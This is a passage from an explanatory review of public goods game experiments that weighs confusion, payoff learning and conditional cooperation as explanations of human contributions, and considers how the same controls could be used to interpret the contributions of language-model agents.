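# Telling confusion from strategic free-riding when AI agents play social dilemma games

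## The public goods game and the ways to read a contribution

In a social dilemma, each member of a group does better by contributing less to a shared purpose, but the group does better if everyone contributes. Paying taxes, keeping one's distance in a pandemic and cutting carbon emissions are all examples. Economists and sociologists have studied social dilemmas in the laboratory since the 1970s, mostly with small games played for money. More recently, researchers have given the same games to AI agents, which are programs in which a large language model (LLM) reads the rules and the history of play and replies with a move.

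An agent's contribution is a single number, which doesn't show why the agent chose it. An agent that keeps all its tokens may have worked out that keeping them earns it more, or it may have misread the rules. An agent that gives generously may also be mistaken. Experimental economists faced this problem with human players decades ago and developed controls for it, many of which can also be used with AI agents.

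### The game and its payoffs

The usual instrument is the linear public goods game. Each of $N$ players receives $e$ tokens and privately decides how many of them, $c_i$, to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by $M$ and divides the result equally among all the players, including those who put nothing in. One contributed token therefore pays back $M/N$ to each player. Economists call this fraction the marginal per capita return (MPCR), here $m$. Player $i$ earns

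$$\pi_i = e - c_i + m\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j$$

or, in words, the endowment, minus the player's own contribution, plus the MPCR times everybody's contributions together.

A player who contributes one more token gives up 1 and gets back $m$, so the player loses whenever $m$ is below 1. The group receives $M$ for that token, so it gains whenever $M$ is above 1. The dilemma exists when both conditions hold, which happens when the multiplier $M$ is larger than 1 but smaller than the number of players.

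*Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) used groups of four, 20 tokens per player and a multiplier of 1.6, which gives an MPCR of 0.4. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) used the same numbers. If players give either everything or nothing, the payoffs are as follows.

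| What the four players do | A contributor earns | A non-contributor earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contribute 20 | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three contribute 20, one contributes 0 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| One contributes 20, three contribute 0 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 | 80 |

A player who switches from contributing 20 tokens to contributing none gains 12 tokens, whatever the other three do, and each of them loses 8. In a single round of this game, every positive contribution is a dominated action, meaning that another action, in this case contributing zero, earns the player more regardless of what the others do.

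Dominance here concerns only the player's own earnings. A player who contributes a token loses 0.6 tokens on balance, and the other three gain 1.2 between them. Someone who values a token for another player at more than half a token for themselves has good reason to contribute. So a dominated choice is not necessarily a mistake, and much of the dispute over these games comes from this.

Researchers often add features to the game when they give it to AI agents. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven LLM agents play 15 rounds with 20 tokens a round and a multiplier of 1.6. Before contributing, each agent joined one of two institutions, only one of which allowed members to reward and punish each other. Each institution divided its pot among its own members, so the MPCR is about 0.23 if all seven agents join the same institution and 0.8 if only two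 do. For an agent alone in its institution, the same rule would give an MPCR of 1.6, and the agent would gain by contributing. An agent therefore has to track how many members its institution has to know its own incentive.

### What players usually do

Average human contributions fall between what pure self-interest and pure devotion to the group would produce. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West collected 237 linear public goods games from 129 studies, with 17,940 participants. The average first contribution was 49% of the endowment, and contributions then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. At that rate, a group would contribute about 27% by the tenth round. In the studies reviewed in *Cooperation over finite horizons* (Ambrus and Pathak, 2010), about 70 to 75% of players gave nothing in the final round.

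Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, pooled 27 studies covering 711 groups. Average contributions were higher when the MPCR was higher, players could communicate, the group stayed together, or the task was framed positively. They were lower among experienced participants and in groups whose members had unequal endowments.

These effects do not establish why people contribute. A higher MPCR reduces what a player loses by contributing, whether the contribution is generous or mistaken. Experienced players may give less because they have understood the payoffs or because earlier groups disappointed them. The framing effect is hard to interpret for a different reason, since a friendlier description of the task does not change any payoff.

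### Reading a single choice

Suppose a player puts 10 of its 20 tokens into the pot in the opening round. Concern for others can explain this only if it involves more than a fixed weight on other people's earnings, such as a limit on how much the player is willing to sacrifice or a dislike of unequal outcomes. Because the payoffs are linear, a player with only a fixed weight would give all 20 tokens if that weight exceeded one half and none otherwise.

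Conditional cooperation more easily produces a contribution of 10, because conditional cooperators give roughly what they expect the others to give. Fischbacher and Gächter asked 140 students in Zurich how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three players, from 0 to 20. They classed 55% as conditional cooperators and 23% as free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others gave. Another 12% gave more as the others gave more, up to a point, and then gave less. The remaining 10% fitted no pattern.

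A selfish player may also give 10 to build a reputation, but only if more rounds remain and it expects the others to respond by contributing more in them. A strategic free-rider understands the payoffs, prefers its own gain and expects no benefit from influencing the others, so it gives 0.

A contribution can also reflect confusion. A player who has to name a number between 0 and 20 without understanding the consequences may well pick one near the middle. Researchers disagree about how common this is among people. Burton-Chellew and West report that early studies put the confused share at around 50%, while more recent work on conditional cooperation put it at 4 to 10%. They favour the view that many players start out confused and learn from their earnings to give less. Such different estimates, for the same game and similar participants, suggest that the methods measure different things.

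A language model's contribution can also be an instruction-following artifact, meaning a choice that comes from the prompt's wording, an assumed goal or the answer format. This has only a loose human counterpart. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five production models in a related game, in which six players must fill a shared pool to a target or risk losing their savings. Four of the five kept contributing when the risk was zero and a contribution could only lose money. The basic prompt never stated the player's goal, said that the group "must" reach the target and hinted twice at an equal split. Telling the agents that only their own cash payoff mattered reduced these contributions for most models, but neutral wording alone did not. Huynh and colleagues call a contribution a "default" if it barely changes with the risk. The term describes only the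 behaviour, not the reasoning behind it.

The same two numbers, 10 and 0, fit nearly every reading:

| Reading | How it yields 10 of 20 | How it yields 0 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | The player wants to help, up to a limit | The player cares, but too little to cover the cost |
| Conditional cooperation | It expects the others to give about 10 | It expects the others to give nothing |
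| Reputation-building | It hopes to draw out later contributions | The last round has come |
| Strategic free-riding | It does not, except by a slip | It wants the highest earnings for itself |
| Confusion | It picks the middle for want of a reason | It believes that contributed tokens are lost |
| Instruction-following artifact | The prompt hints at an even split | The prompt names own payoff as the only goal |

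An average contribution rate of 50%, even over many games, can come from players who each give half or from an even mix of full contributors and free riders. *SODE* (2026), a framework for evaluating the social behaviour of LLM agents, starts from a similar observation that identical scores can hide different conduct, such as passive compliance that a partner can easily exploit. According to *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), a cooperation rate from one payoff matrix could be a stable property of the model, an artefact of scale and framing, or the result of some other strategic rule.

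Results from 2026 show that such rates can differ widely. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of four social dilemmas, current models mostly defected when no mechanism supported cooperation, while four of the five models that Huynh and colleagues tested in the pool game gave about a fair share at every positive level of risk. The two studies used different models and different games, and in the pool game contributing can be in the player's own interest when the risk is high. Neither rate is strong evidence of a model's disposition until someone has varied the game and the prompt.

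### Repetition and the known last round

Most experiments repeat the game for about ten rounds. If the players know which round is the last, backward induction still predicts that selfish players never contribute. In round ten there is no future to influence, so a selfish player gives nothing. In round nine every player can foresee this, and nothing they do will change it, so giving is again a pure loss. The same reasoning applies to round eight and every earlier round.

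The argument requires every player to be selfish, and also to be sure that the others are selfish, that the others are sure of it in turn, and that everyone will carry the reasoning through. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a little doubt can lead selfish players to cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma is a social dilemma in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the paper's model, one player thinks there is a small probability $\delta$ that the other can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. A selfish player who defects too early reveals that it is not a tit-for-tat player, and both players then defect for the rest of the game. With enough rounds left, it does better to act like a tit-for-tat player and keep the cooperation going.

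The number of rounds in which anyone defects is then capped at a level that depends on $\delta$ and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. But the guarantee is weak for short games. Suppose each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.5 for defecting on a cooperator and −1 for cooperating with a defector. With $\delta$ at 10%, the paper's formula guarantees unbroken cooperation, in the equilibria that are best for the players, only while more than 73 rounds remain. Kreps and colleagues point out that their bounds are loose, so cooperation may well survive in shorter games, but the theorem does not establish it for ten rounds.

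Ambrus and Pathak reach a similar conclusion for public goods games in which players know who is selfish. Their model mixes selfish players with reciprocal ones, who give more when others have given more. A selfish player contributes early because this raises what the reciprocal players give later, and stops once too few rounds remain for it to recover what it gives.

Their experiments support this. Among experienced players, 69% predicted that nobody would give anything in the tenth round, yet they gave more than half their endowment on average in the first. When the others' average first-round contribution was one unit higher, a player gave 0.73 units more in the second round. If that response carried over to the four-player game above, giving one more token now would lead the other three to give about 0.73 more tokens in total in the next round, worth 0.29 to the giver. The giver loses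 0.6 on the original token, so the response would have to last about three rounds to recover the loss. Players classified as selfish based on an earlier gift-giving game stopped contributing between rounds five and six on average, and reciprocal players between rounds seven and eight.

Contributing nothing is the dominant choice within a single round but not over the whole game, because partners may react. A selfish player who fully understands the game can therefore contribute in round one. The decline that follows looks much like what we would see from disappointed conditional cooperators or from players who are gradually learning. One-shot games and known final rounds remove the reputation motive, but the minority who still contribute could be acting from kindness or confusion.

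### Why an evaluator needs to know

For someone deciding whether to deploy an agent, each explanation calls for a different fix. An agent that misreads the payoffs needs clearer rules, or help with the arithmetic and with tracking the state of the game. If the prompt produced the choice, the prompt needs rewriting. A selfish disposition calls for different incentives, sanctions or different training, and explaining the rules better won't change it. A better explanation could even reduce contributions, since a selfish agent that had been contributing by mistake will stop once it understands the game.

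*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) gives some direct evidence that the remedies differ. In its experiments, groups of ten LLM agents exchanged information that each needed to finish its tasks. Agents lost nothing by sharing, so this was not a social dilemma, and every agent had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. To locate the failures, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible output without automation and 95% when the system answered all requests, which points to a failure to send. Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 31% without automation and only 26% when the system answered requests, but 86% when the system made them, so its trouble was in requesting information and submitting finished work. Step-by-step protocols roughly doubled the output of models that struggled with execution, while a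 small bonus for sharing helped those that withheld information.

Even this separation is imperfect. When o3-mini played unaided, it answered about 95% of the requests it received, and its groups reached 50% of the best output. When requests were automated, output fell to 17%. The automation probably changed the task, perhaps by flooding the agents with requests, rather than making the model suddenly unwilling to share. Some of what the experiment counts as a failure to cooperate may therefore be difficulty handling the changed task.

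## Learning from payoffs or reacting to others: why human contributions fall

Economists have two main explanations for why contributions fall as people repeat a public goods game. One is that most players are conditional cooperators, who cut back when others give less than they expected. The other is that most players want to earn as much as they can but do not realise at first that contributing costs them money. They gradually learn from their earnings to keep their tokens. Both explanations lead to widespread free-riding, but only the second implies that most players wanted to free-ride from the start.

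Researchers cannot tell from an ordinary experiment whether players are learning from payoffs or reacting to others, because players see both their own earnings and the others' contributions after each round, and the two move together. For example, in the four-player game with an MPCR of 0.4, a player who gives 5 tokens while the other three give 15 between them earns 23. If the player gives 10 in the next round and the others give 30, the player earns 26. A conditional cooperator would now give more because the others did. A selfish player learning by trial and error might do the same, since the larger contribution came with larger earnings.

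### Conditional cooperators who undercut each other

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured conditional cooperation with the strategy method, in which players state in advance what they would do in each possible situation. Forty-four students in Zurich played the four-player game once. Each chose an ordinary contribution and then filled in a table with 21 rows, one for each average contribution the other three might make, from 0 to 20 tokens. In each group, a die roll picked one player whose table would count, and the other three made their ordinary contributions. If those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, the fourth gave the amount in their table for an average of 6.

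Any row could determine real payments, so a selfish player who understood the game had reason to enter zero in every row. The game was played only once, so nobody could gain from a reputation. Half of the students (22) entered contributions that rose with the others' average. Thirteen entered only zeros, although this group still gave 2 tokens on average in the ordinary decision. Six entered hump-shaped contributions, which rose until the others gave about 10 tokens and then fell, and three fitted none of these types.

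Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most of the rest tended to contribute less than the others, and 12% of the entries in the 22 tables were higher than the average they responded to. Fischbacher and colleagues suggested this could explain why contributions fall. If people aim a little below the group average, the average falls, and they then aim below the new one.

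Fischbacher and Gächter tested this idea with their 140 students, who filled in the same kind of table and also played ten ordinary rounds. The experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round to limit reputation-building, and asked the students each time what they expected the others to give. On average, expectations followed

$$b_t = 0.415\,\bar{c}_{t-1} + 0.569\,b_{t-1} + 0.118$$

where $b_t$ is what a player expects the others to give on average in round $t$, and $\bar{c}_{t-1}$ is what the others gave in the round before. The two weights add up to 0.984, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. Expectations therefore do not sink by themselves, and fall only if contributions fall.

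The researchers then simulated the ten rounds under different assumptions. When the simulated players updated their expectations in this way and gave exactly what they expected others to give, contributions stayed at the opening level of about 8 tokens. When the players used the students' real tables, contributions declined, because the average table amounts to giving 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 times the others' average contribution. If everyone follows that rule and expects the last round to repeat, contributions go from 8 to 4.4, 2.8 and 2.1, and level off near 1.7. Real contributions fell more slowly, because people revised their expectations gradually and gave somewhat more than their tables implied.

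Everybody in this simulation is the same imperfect conditional cooperator, so cooperation can decline without any free riders. The version with the students' own tables and estimated expectations closely matched the real averages, but the match is less impressive because Fischbacher and Gächter had estimated its equations from the same sessions.

The larger problem is that a table records what a player would do but not why. A selfish student who wrongly believes that matching the others pays best would also fill in a table where contributions rise with those of the others. Fischbacher and Gächter set this possibility aside because every student had answered ten control questions correctly, but researchers who favour the learning explanation do not accept that this is enough to rule out confusion.

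### Learning inside a black box

To study trial-and-error learning on its own, researchers have hidden the game from the people playing it. In a black-box experiment, players in a public goods game choose a number, or put coins into a virtual box, and see what they get back. They do not know the payoff rule, or that other people's choices affect their earnings. They therefore cannot be generous to their groupmates or disappointed in them, so any systematic decline in contributions must come from learning.

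In *Confusion and Reinforcement Learning in Experimental Public Goods Games*, Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2009) had 60 students in Adelaide choose a number from 0 to 20 in each of 20 rounds, seeing only their own earnings. They then played 20 rounds of the standard game with full instructions. Another 36 students played only the standard game and behaved much as the first group did in it, so the earlier rounds had not noticeably changed how the first group played.

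Choices in the black box fell from 53% of the maximum to 36%. A very simple learning rule reproduced this decline. Each simulated player takes the midpoint of its last two choices and picks its next choice at random from the side where the higher-earning choice lies. If it earned more by giving 6 than by giving 12, for example, it next picks a number from 0 to 9. When the last two choices or their payoffs are equal, it picks at random from the whole range.

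The same rule could not explain the standard game, where contributions dropped from 58% to 17%. Contributions fell by an average of 0.44 tokens a round, compared with 0.18 in the black box. Bayer and colleagues divided the black-box figure by the standard one and attributed 41% of the decline to learning. They regard this as a lower bound because confused players in the standard game have at least read the rules, and so should learn faster than people who know nothing about the game.

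That argument covers how confused people are, but the calculation also depends on how many are confused. It assumes that every player in the standard game started out ignorant. If some understood the payoffs from the first round, their contributions fell for another reason, and learning could account for less than 41%. The figure does not appear in the abstract of the revised paper, *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber, 2012; published in a journal in 2013). The abstract concludes only that cooperation and its decay are "not a pure artefact of confusion and learning", and it questions the common assumption that confusion makes people look more cooperative than they are.

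The 2009 paper has better evidence that people react to each other. In the standard game, the contributions of 32 of the 60 students were positively correlated with what their groupmates had given a round earlier. In the black box, only four were. Some of that difference may reflect the steeper decline in the standard game, since two series that both fall over time will be correlated anyway. But in a regression that allowed for changes common to everyone in a given round, a player still gave about 0.32 tokens more in the next round when the others' average went up by one token. In the black box, the effect was close to zero.

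Other black-box experiments support the learning explanation more strongly. Burton-Chellew and West (2022) recount in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* that their original experiment found nearly the same decline in the black box as in a standard game where players saw each other's decisions. In both, contributions started at 40 to 50% and fell to about 15% by the sixteenth round.

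This decline is much faster than the one in Adelaide. The instructions may be part of the reason. Bayer and colleagues warned their students that other factors affected their income and could change from period to period, which gave the students a reason not to trust experience. Putting coins into a box may also feel more like spending than picking a number does. There seems to be no single speed of learning that one could subtract from the decline in a standard game. Even if the two curves matched perfectly, that would show only that learning is enough to produce the usual decline. Burton-Chellew and West concede this about their own result, though they argue that the result leaves no grounds for rejecting self-interest unless one assumes that players understood the game.

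### Why some games decline faster than others

If players learn from their earnings, they should learn faster when their own choice has a clear effect on those earnings. Burton-Chellew and West, in their study of 237 games, turned this into a prediction. With an endowment of 1, a player who contributes everything loses $1-m$ on balance, while the other $N-1$ players can add as much as $m(N-1)$. The share of the possible range of earnings that the player controls is therefore

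$$i = \frac{|1-m|}{|1-m| + m(N-1)}$$

With three players and an MPCR of 0.4, this influence is 43%. It drops to 12% with twelve players, and to 11% with three players and an MPCR of 0.8. In the last two cases, the other players' choices mostly hide the cost of contributing.

Black-box experiments with these three settings matched the predictions. Over 16 rounds, contributions fell from 46% to 15% in the high-influence setting and finished just above 50% in the other two. Burton-Chellew and West later let new players continue for 40 rounds in the two difficult settings, this time with hidden computer players that chose at random. Final contributions were 5 to 6 coins out of 20, compared with 9 to 10 after 16 rounds. People could still learn in these settings, but many would not have done so within the ten rounds of a typical experiment.

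The 237 published games showed the same pattern. Contributions fell faster in smaller groups and where the MPCR was lower, and influence predicted the speed of the decline better than those two variables did separately. Altruism could also produce this pattern. A higher MPCR makes giving cheaper, and each token helps more people in a larger group, so altruists might keep contributing for longer in those games. Burton-Chellew and West compared their learning explanation with several prosocial ones and concluded that learning fits best. The comparison is observational, since different laboratories chose the settings for their own purposes.

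Contributions generally fell faster, and influence mattered less, when an experiment also displayed groupmates' earnings. Within a group, whoever gives less in a round always earns more. The display makes this obvious, even where a player's own earnings are a poor guide. Players who already understood the payoffs could have worked it out from the contributions, so this result is harder to reconcile with the view that players understand the rules.

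The analysis also covered ten games with an MPCR above 1, where giving everything is best for both the player and the group. Players began by contributing 66% on average. Neither selfishness nor altruism can explain this if they understood the game. Contributions then tended to rise faster where players had more influence over their earnings. Spite could explain the low start, as the authors note, but a wish to match other people's generosity does not obviously explain why contributions rose faster when players had more influence.

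### Showing earnings and contributions separately

One objection to black boxes and strategy tables is that people may behave differently in them than in the ordinary game. Burton-Chellew and Guérin avoided this problem by keeping the standard game and instructions and changing only the feedback. They put 616 participants in Lausanne into 154 groups of four, which stayed together for nine rounds. Depending on their group, players saw no feedback after each round, only the contributions, only their own earnings, or both contributions and earnings. Some of the groups that saw contributions were shown each person's decision and others only the average, but this difference did not affect the main conclusion.

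| Feedback after each round | Groups | Decline per round, in percentage points | Groups with a significant decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | about 1.0 | 24% |
| Contributions only | 53 | 1.9 | 36% |
| Own earnings only | 40 | 3.6 | 70% |
| Both | 40 | about 3.4 | 65% |

(The rates for no feedback and for both kinds follow from the differences that Burton-Chellew and Guérin report.)

Contributions fell from 49% to 18% among players who saw only their earnings, and from 47% to 29% among those who saw only contributions. They fell faster in the earnings-only group, by 1.7 percentage points a round (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 2.7).

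Players who see only their earnings can work out what the others gave, so a conditional cooperator could still react to it. The most informative comparison is therefore between groups that saw only contributions and groups that saw both contributions and earnings. Players who know the rules and the contributions can calculate their own earnings, so displaying the earnings adds no information. Yet displaying them made contributions fall faster, by an extra 1.5 points a round. Most players evidently did not make the calculation, or did not understand what the result meant for them.

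There is weaker evidence that seeing other people's contributions has no effect. Burton-Chellew and Guérin call the effect negligible because contributions fell 0.9 points a round faster than in groups without feedback, a difference that was not statistically significant. But 0.9 points is about half of the whole decline among players who saw contributions. The confidence interval runs from a decline 2.2 points faster to one 0.5 points slower, and the comparison included only 21 groups without feedback. These data are also consistent with a moderate reaction to others.

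The share of the decline attributed to earnings feedback also depends on the order in which the two kinds of feedback are added to the analysis. Contributions fell by 3.4 points a round in groups that saw both kinds. About 1.0 point of that decline occurs even without feedback, perhaps because people reread the instructions and thought again. Earnings feedback accounts for 1.5 points, or 44% of the total, if it is added after feedback on contributions. If it is added first, it accounts for 2.6 points, or 76%, and feedback on contributions adds nothing. Learning accounts for a substantial part of the decline in either case, but the experiment does not determine a single share.

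After the game, 568 participants chose the description that best fitted their motives when playing with other people.

| Motive | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Making as much money as possible for oneself | 54% |
| Avoiding unequal outcomes | 28% |
| Making as much money as possible for the group, even at a personal cost | 12% |
| Making more money than the others | 6% |

Burton-Chellew and Guérin treat the 60% who chose one of the two self-regarding answers as a lower bound, because people rarely exaggerate their selfishness. But the figure may be too high, because participants answered after contributions had collapsed in many groups, and someone who began generously and gave up could well describe their motive as making money. Asking before the first round would have been more informative, although it might have changed how people played. Burton-Chellew and Guérin also tested participants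 with computer partners and asked them a question about the payoffs, and they read both results as signs of widespread confusion.

### What still favours conditional cooperation

Some older findings are hard to explain by learning alone. Fischbacher and Gächter cite a 1988 experiment in which James Andreoni stopped the game and restarted it, and contributions went back up. People who had learned that giving loses money should not have forgotten it so quickly, but conditional cooperators might see a restart as a chance for the group to do better. The finding is weaker evidence against learning if people had only a vague idea of the payoffs, since they might also experiment again when told of a fresh start.

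Fischbacher and Gächter's data allow a more direct test. Half of their sessions began with the tables and half with the ten rounds of play. If playing had taught selfish people to free-ride, the students who filled in their tables afterwards should have entered zeros much more often. Eighteen of them entered only zeros, compared with 14 of those who filled in the tables first, and the two groups' tables did not differ significantly. Burton-Chellew and Guérin cite a later experiment in which conditional cooperation weakened with experience, so the stability of these preferences is still disputed.

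Hartig, Irlenbusch and Kölle (2014) found that conditional cooperators were willing to give more when others' contributions varied less, and that more people followed the example of a low contributor than that of a high one. This kind of asymmetry would lower contributions even in a group whose average contribution was fairly high.

Researchers on the learning side explain such reactions without appealing to fairness. They argue that players who think the most profitable choice depends on what the others do will watch them for selfish reasons. In *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games*, Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015) reported that a rule in which players learn to increase their own income best described individual behaviour, and that conditional cooperation disappeared once the consequences of cooperating were made clearer. Burton-Chellew and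 West later wrote that, in their work with Nax, players responded to their groupmates' decisions only when they could not see their groupmates' earnings.

On balance, the human evidence supports the view that contributions fall both because people learn from their payoffs and because they react to others. It is hard to explain the effect of redundant earnings information if everyone understood the game, or the reactions that Bayer and colleagues measured if people attended only to their own payoffs. Neither group of researchers has shown that its explanation accounts for nearly all of the decline.

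### Falling contributions in AI agents

Language-model agents do not reliably reduce their contributions over time as humans do. In the 15-round game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, some models kept cooperation high, some moved in and out of cooperation, some gradually cooperated less, and others stuck to a fixed strategy whatever happened. The gradual declines are hard to compare with the human ones because these agents could also change institutions, one of which let them punish each other.

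No published experiment appears to have shown some groups of language-model agents only their earnings and other groups only the others' contributions. Until one does, a decline in such agents' contributions could reflect either learning from payoffs or reacting to others, the two explanations economists have debated for people. The four feedback conditions used in Lausanne would be easy to copy. An agent that has been told the rules could calculate the missing information. If it gave 10 of its 20 tokens and earned 24, the pot must have held 35 tokens, so the other three gave 25. As with people, a faster decline when the prompt adds earnings the agent could have calculated would suggest that it had not worked out the payoffs for itself.

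Language models differ from human players in two ways that would affect the design. A model's parameters normally stay fixed during a game, so it can learn from earlier rounds only through its prompt or stored notes. If the prompt leaves out past earnings and the model cannot work them out from the rest, it cannot learn from payoffs, and flat contributions don't show whether it could learn if it had that information. The model was also probably trained on reports of public goods experiments, including the usual decline in contributions. It might lower its own contributions to match those reports, which makes the condition without feedback more important than it was in Lausanne. For the same reason, a black box would have to avoid familiar details such as 20 tokens and groups of four.

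An agent trained by reward that adjusts its choices only to its own earnings is a payoff-based learner by construction, like the simulated players of Bayer and colleagues, whose choices drifted down even though they had no information about other players. A decline during such an agent's training is therefore not evidence of disappointment with others. But if the agent also observes its partners' past moves, training can teach it to respond to them when doing so increases its reward, and its behaviour may look like conditional cooperation. To tell whether it is still only pursuing reward, an experimenter would have to change the payoffs so that responding to others no longer increases its reward, train the agent further, and see whether it stops.

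## Replacing the other players with computers

Varying the feedback shows whether players learn from their earnings, but not how much of their contributions came from confusion. To measure that, experimenters have replaced the other players with computers.

In the four-player game with an MPCR of 0.4, a person whose three partners are programs still loses 0.6 tokens on every token contributed. The 1.2 tokens that would have gone to the partners now go to nobody, so concern for others gives the player no reason to contribute. If the programs also follow a fixed schedule, the player cannot increase their later contributions by contributing now. Experimenters therefore attribute anything the player still contributes to confusion.

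Suppose people give 10 tokens on average in a group of humans and 6 in a group with computers. Subtracting one from the other leaves 4 tokens for concern for others and strategic motives. Confusion accounts for the other 6 tokens, or 60%. In general,

$$\text{share due to confusion} = \frac{\text{average contribution with computers}}{\text{average contribution with humans}}$$

The formula is correct only if confused people contribute as much when playing with computers as they do when playing with humans. Nobody can directly observe whether they do, and most objections to the method concern this assumption.

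### How large the confused share is

Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, ran this control with 52 students at the University of Arizona. Twenty played ten rounds in ordinary groups of four, each with 50 tokens a round and an MPCR of 0.5. The other 32 each played with three computers, which together gave three quarters of what the average human group had given in the same round. The human groups averaged 124 tokens in round one, so the computers gave 93. Before each decision, the experimenters told these players what the computers would give and reminded them that they could not influence it.

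In Houser and Kurzban's experiment, players contributed 52.8% of their tokens when playing with humans and 28.6% when playing with computers, which puts the share of contributions due to confusion at 54%. Over the course of the game, contributions fell from 46% to 14% with computers, but only from 62% to 51% with humans. Houser and Kurzban concluded that declining confusion could explain the whole decline in the human groups.

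Taken literally, the subtraction implies that confusion fell by 32 percentage points while contributions in the human groups fell by 11, so contributions from social motives must have risen from 16% of the endowment to 37%. Nothing in the experiment accounts for such a rise. Players may have learned faster with the computers, or the five human groups may have been unusual. Houser and Kurzban note that these groups cooperated more than most groups in similar games.

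Cotten, Ferraro and Vossler (2005), in *Can public goods experiments inform policy?*, criticise two features of this design. Players saw the computers' contributions before deciding, while players in human groups saw their partners' contributions only afterwards. The computers also contributed a smoothed average, not the amounts any real partners had given. In the "virtual-player method" they describe, each person with computer partners has a "twin" in a human group, and both see the same contributions in each round. Each player also has a sealed envelope listing the computers' moves, to open after the game as proof that the moves were fixed in advance.

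In *The Source and Significance of Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Ferraro and Vossler (2010) used this method over 25 rounds with 160 students at Georgia State University, half of them in human groups. Students gave 32.5% of their endowment with humans and 16.8% with computers, so by this measure confusion accounted for 52% of the giving in human groups. Contributions also declined with the computers, mostly because players followed their programmed partners' falling contributions. Ferraro and Vossler therefore concluded that confusion does not fade with repetition, contrary to Houser and Kurzban.

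Cotten and colleagues also gave 53 students ten one-shot decisions in which the group size and the returns from contributing varied. Doubling the marginal per-capita return (MPCR) from 0.4 to 0.8 raised the average contribution from 5.2 to 9.9 tokens out of 25 with human partners, and from 2.7 to 7.7 with computers. A standard statistical model of altruism estimated that players would give up 5 to 15 cents to raise another person's earnings by a dollar, and 4 to 16 cents to do the same for a computer. Since nobody can be altruistic towards a program that earns nothing, the model was probably measuring how players reacted to changing numbers they did not understand.

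### Conditional cooperation with computers

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, applied the control to the contribution tables introduced by Fischbacher and colleagues. They told 72 participants that their three partners were computers. According to the paper, as quoted by the popular science site ZME Science, 50% were conditional cooperators and 21% gave nothing regardless of what the computers gave. Fischbacher and Gächter had found 55% and 23% for the same two groups when the partners were human.

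People who misunderstood the game also tended to cooperate more. In a statement from the University of Oxford, Burton-Chellew said that many conditional cooperators seemed to think generosity would make them money. A player who believed this would match a computer's contributions as readily as a person's.

The comparison with Fischbacher and Gächter involves different participants, so it cannot show how any one person's answers change with the type of partner. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) reports an experiment in which each of 845 people in Lausanne filled in the table twice, once for human partners and once for computers that chose at random. They had to click a button confirming that they understood they were in a group with only the computer.

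When playing with humans, 76% of participants cooperated conditionally, compared with 69% when playing with computers. Only 7% cooperated conditionally with humans but gave nothing to computers, as we would expect from someone who understood the game and cared about fairness. But that 7% leaves out anyone who cared about others and also misunderstood the payoffs. Among those who gave something to humans, only 24% filled in the two tables identically, so the type of partner may have made some difference to many of the rest.

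The estimates from the various experiments differ widely:

| Experiment | Given with humans | Given with computers | Confused share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houser and Kurzban, ten rounds | 52.8% | 28.6% | 54% |
| Ferraro and Vossler, 25 rounds | 32.5% | 16.8% | 52% |
| Cotten and colleagues, ten one-shot decisions | 35% | 27% | about 75% |
| Lausanne, contribution tables | 34% | 30% | 89% |

The two highest shares come from experiments where players answered a series of similar questions with changing numbers. This format may prompt confused people to vary their answers and give more than they would in an ordinary game. If so, the 89% applies more to the tables than to public goods games in general. Researchers still dispute the extent of confusion, most recently in an exchange between Wang and colleagues and Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue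 in public goods game experiments*.

### The restart effect

Contributions jumped when Andreoni restarted the game. Researchers call this the "restart effect" and have often taken it as evidence of altruism. Burton-Chellew (2022), in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, reproduced the jump but found that it disappeared when players could not see each other's contributions, and so could not influence each other. The jump still occurred when players knew that their partners were computers replaying human decisions.

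Burton-Chellew attributes the effect to self-interest combined with mistaken beliefs about the payoffs. Selfish players might contribute after a restart to encourage others, and confused ones might do so even when the others are programs that cannot respond. In a preprint of the same work, Burton-Chellew reported that some ways of programming the computers made contributions rise towards the end of the game, so players evidently took cues even from machines. The jump disappeared when contributions were hidden, but this is weaker evidence of selfishness, because someone who wanted to revive cooperation for everyone's sake would also see little point in setting an example nobody would notice.

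Cooperation also rebounds after restarts outside the laboratory. *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* examined borrowers who shared responsibility for group loans. Their financial contribution rate fell by an average of 0.64% a round within a loan cycle and rose by 4.24% when the next cycle began. According to the magazine Nautilus, the data covered 7,108 borrowers in Sierra Leone, who lost access to credit if their group failed to repay. Misread instructions can't easily explain such a rebound. But because each borrower stood to lose credit, the result is consistent with strategic cooperation as well as altruism.

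### Whether confused people treat humans and computers alike

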